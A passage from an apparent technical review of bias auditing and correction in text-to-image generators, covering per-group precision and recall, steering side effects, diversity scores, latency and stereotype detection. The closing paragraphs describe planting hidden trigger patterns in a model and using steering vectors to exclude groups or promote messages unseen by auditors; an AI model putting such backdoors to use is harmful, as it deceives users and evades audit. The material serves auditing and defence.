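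They illustrate this with two sets of generated faces that have the same ratio of men to women. In set A, they added mild noise to every picture and duplicated some pictures of each gender. In set B, they added strong noise to the pictures of men and duplicated only pictures of men. Noise lowers precision, and duplicates lower recall, which measures how much of the variety in real photos the output covers.

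| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall precision | 79% | 77% |
| Overall recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision, men and women | 74% and 72% | 67% and 96% |
| Recall, men and women | 48% and 45% | 2% and 91% |

An auditor who saw only the first two rows would rate the sets as nearly equal.

The gaps in real generators are smaller. Vérine and colleagues fine-tuned two face generators to accept gender as an input, then requested equal numbers of men and women. Recall, which measures variety, was 7.7 points higher for men in one model and 9.7 in the other. When they balanced the original models with a filter instead, the gaps were 4.5 and 2.2 points. In the fine-tuned model with the 7.7-point gap, FID was almost identical for men (3.36) and women (3.37). An audit needs recall or another measure of variety for each group, because FID alone can miss the difference.

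Their remedy retrains the generator on whichever group it currently imitates worse. In one model, this cut the recall gap between men and women from 4.2 points to 0.2. Recall fell for both groups, and the gap narrowed because men's fell more, from 91.7% to 86.6%, while women's fell from 87.5% to 86.4%.

### Attributes that move together

Steering one attribute can change another. In the eyeglasses test on the small face generator, the strongest setting raised the share of people with glasses from 7% to 39%. It also moved the gender split from about 57–43 to 74–26.

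Some of this shift may come from the original pictures. If most people with glasses are men, even a perfect filter that selects more people with glasses will select more men. But this cannot explain the whole shift. Even if everyone with glasses had the same gender, filtering until 39% of people had glasses would give that gender a share of at most 72%. The steering must have added some of the shift, and probably much more than 2 points, since people with glasses include both men and women.

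This comparison with a filter also helps to interpret other side effects. When DeCoDi corrected the gender skew among nurses, far fewer of them looked young. Filtering the uncorrected images for male nurses would show whether the generator's few male nurses already look older or whether the correction aged them.

Guidance can also make an attribute appear in the wrong place. d'Audiffret and colleagues tried a version of their adapter for Stable Diffusion that read only the network's middle layer. It balanced gender but tended to draw glasses as a bright mask on the lower face. A classifier might count such an image as a success, so a person has to check a sample of the images.

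### Loss of variety

A correction can balance the groups and still make the people in each group look alike, as when Debias Anything without its diversity term turned all six faces in a set towards the camera. Measures of variety across the whole set can miss this. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set, from 1 if all are identical up to the number of images if they have nothing in common. Suppose a generator has only two pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, with nothing in common. With 90% men the score is 1.38, and an equal split raises it to 2, although the generator still has only two pictures. Calculated separately for each group, the score would be 1 before and after balancing.

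In the eyeglasses test, the diversity term that d'Audiffret and colleagues chose to restore variety raised the Vendi score from 6.62 to 6.91 but worsened FID from 11.5 to 12.4. The shares had moved slightly closer to those of the reference photos, so the researchers conclude that the pictures had become less like real ones. The term also increased generation time by 12% in that test and by 3% in the gender test.

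### Added waiting time

A correction's effect on speed depends mainly on how often it runs the denoising network. Embedding arithmetic and FairFlow add vectors during the usual passes, so they add almost no time. Fair Diffusion's extra noise estimates roughly double the computation. FairImagen's 3.2 seconds is surprisingly long for a method that mostly multiplies vectors by a matrix, and may reflect how Chen and colleagues implemented it.

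Methods that compute gradients are slower. Parihar and colleagues found that steering with an ordinary image classifier was seven times slower than steering through h-space. Text Embedding Steering made generating each image about 12 times slower, and optimising the whole sampling run takes at least 30 times as long as ordinary sampling.

A filter may feel faster to people waiting for their pictures than a correction that uses the same amount of computation. A provider with enough graphics cards can generate six candidates at once and filter them in little more than the time it takes to generate one image. Repeated optimisation rounds cannot run in parallel, because each starts from the result of the last.

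### Groups that the generator rarely draws for a prompt

Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws almost no male nurses or receptionists unless the prompt specifies men, and even with Debias Anything, most of the nurses and receptionists it drew were still women. d'Audiffret and colleagues explain that guidance can only favour images the model already tends to draw, while methods such as DiffLens change what the network computes.

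The results for DiffLens support this. Its gender FD averages 0.046 over four occupations, so no single occupation can exceed 0.184, which corresponds to a split of 63 to 37. If the classifier is right, at least 37% of the nurses DiffLens produces must be men. The generator can therefore draw male nurses, and the problem with Debias Anything is how it steers. D'Audiffret and colleagues may also have trained its adapter on too few pictures of male nurses, because their prompts named no gender. Adding pictures from prompts such as "a male nurse" might help, though the method would then require specifying the attribute in advance.

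Age shows the same pattern. Debias Anything left an FD of about 0.08 for nurses and 0.09 for doctors, but 0.28 for firefighters and 0.38 for receptionists. The uncorrected model seems to draw mainly middle-aged male firefighters and young female receptionists, so people over 60 are far from its usual output. The steering also doesn't match the classifier's age groups. Steering towards "a young person" probably produces people in their twenties, but the classifier's youngest group ends at 19, so someone who looks 25 counts as middle-aged even if the steering worked.

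Correction is much more limited when the training data contained almost no pictures of a group. Steering cannot favour images the generator has not learned to produce, and a longer prompt will not add that ability. The remaining options are to edit the finished picture with a model that can draw the group, use a different generator or retrain this one.

### Stereotypes within a group

Even a correction that follows Jeffrey's rule exactly will preserve stereotypes within each group. Suppose 10% of the pictured doctors are women, and 90% of the men but only 50% of the women wear a stethoscope. After the correction, half the doctors are women, but the 40-point gap in stethoscope wearing remains. Viewers see many more women as doctors, but women without a stethoscope, who look less like doctors than most of the men do, now make up 25% of all pictures instead of 5%.

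Steering can do better than a filter here because it may keep the clothes from the original picture. d'Audiffret and colleagues show six doctors and six firefighters before and after a gender correction. The white coats, stethoscopes and helmets stayed, but two of the three firefighters who became women also gained a hood under the helmet, so the correction changed more than the face and hair. An auditor can measure such effects by counting details like tools, uniforms and smiles separately for each group.

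Stereotypes can also involve roles, as they did in DALL·E 3's pictures of pairs of people. A set of pictures of a manager and an assistant could show 50% women while every manager is a man. Auditors therefore have to record who has which role, as well as who is in the picture. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön cite work showing that naming a group together with an unrelated object can reveal stereotypes that tests of a single concept miss.

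A vision-language model can look for skewed details that an auditor did not anticipate. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting 17 skews in copies of Stable Diffusion 2. In one copy, prompts that combined "president" with "writing" produced a bald man with a red tie. Other planted details included hats, tattoos and hairstyles, which a demographic classifier would not detect. The vision-language model examined a few images for each prompt and listed details that appeared unusually often. It detected the planted patterns with 91.6% accuracy.

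Ordinary stereotypes would be harder to catch than the planted details, which appeared in about 90% of the pictures. Cai and colleagues flag a detail only if it is at least 60 percentage points more common than expected. If a detail should appear in 40% of the pictures of women but appears in 80%, the excess is 40 points and the check will miss it. Pooling the groups makes this worse. If only 8% of the pictures show women, a detail present in all of those pictures and no others appears in 8% of the pictures overall. Running the check separately for each group, with a lower threshold, would catch more stereotypes but also produce more false alarms. The remedy in *AutoDebias* is to retrain the model.

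### Attributes and identities outside the measurements

When an attribute has no reliable appearance, a target share can create the stereotype that the operator wanted to avoid. A portrait rarely shows a person's religion, sexual orientation or social class, so a classifier can only detect visible signs that some members of a group display. Suppose a religious group makes up 10% of a population and a fifth of its members wear recognisable religious dress. An accurate set of portraits would show the dress in 2% of the pictures. If the operator corrected the set until the classifier detected the group in 10% of the pictures, the dress would appear five times too often and suggest that nearly every member wears it.

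Another problem is that some people don't fit the classifier's categories. In some tests, Parihar and colleagues divided people into Black and white and counted people with brown skin as Black. Under that rule, a set of images could meet a 50% target for Black people without showing any Black people.

The race results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have a similar problem. FairFace, the classifier in that test, also has categories for Latino and Middle Eastern people. The test seems to drop these categories without rescaling the others, so any probability FairFace assigns to them counts as a shortfall in the four remaining groups. If the dropped categories received 40% of the probability, the four groups could have exactly 15% each and FD would still be 0.20. This might explain why Debias Anything's race FD was so similar for all four occupations, between 0.17 and 0.21, and why no method in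 the table scored below 0.175. Dropping the categories this way also means that a method could improve its score by drawing fewer people who look Latino or Middle Eastern.

### Using the same control to exclude a group

d'Audiffret and colleagues warn that any method that controls an attribute can also set a group's share to zero. Excluding a small group is easier than balancing it. If 8% of the generated images show women, reaching an equal split with a perfect filter takes 6.25 generated images for each one kept, while removing all the women takes 1.09.

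Parihar and colleagues tested Balancing Act on deliberately uneven targets, including one of 90% Black and 10% white faces. The FD fell from 0.734 to 0.325, which corresponds to a fall in the white share from about 62% to 33%. The method fell far short of the target but easily pushed the output away from balance. Whether such a target is abusive depends on its use. The paper describes a legitimate use, generating extra pictures of Black people to train a fairer race classifier.

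An outsider would find it hard to prove that an operator excluded a group on purpose. If a generator normally draws women in 8% of pictures, a set of 36 independent pictures has only a 5% chance of including none. But the outsider has to know the normal share, and some uncorrected generators draw women in only 1 to 3% of pictures for certain occupations. A record of the target shares would be much better evidence than the pictures alone.

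The same kind of control can be used to promote a product or a political message. Cai and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs 10 to 15 dollars to plant a hidden pattern, such as a branded T-shirt that appears only when a prompt contains two particular words. That attack retrains the model, but an operator could get a similar effect by switching on a stored steering vector for certain prompts or users. An auditor who used other prompts, or an ordinary test account, would find nothing unusual.
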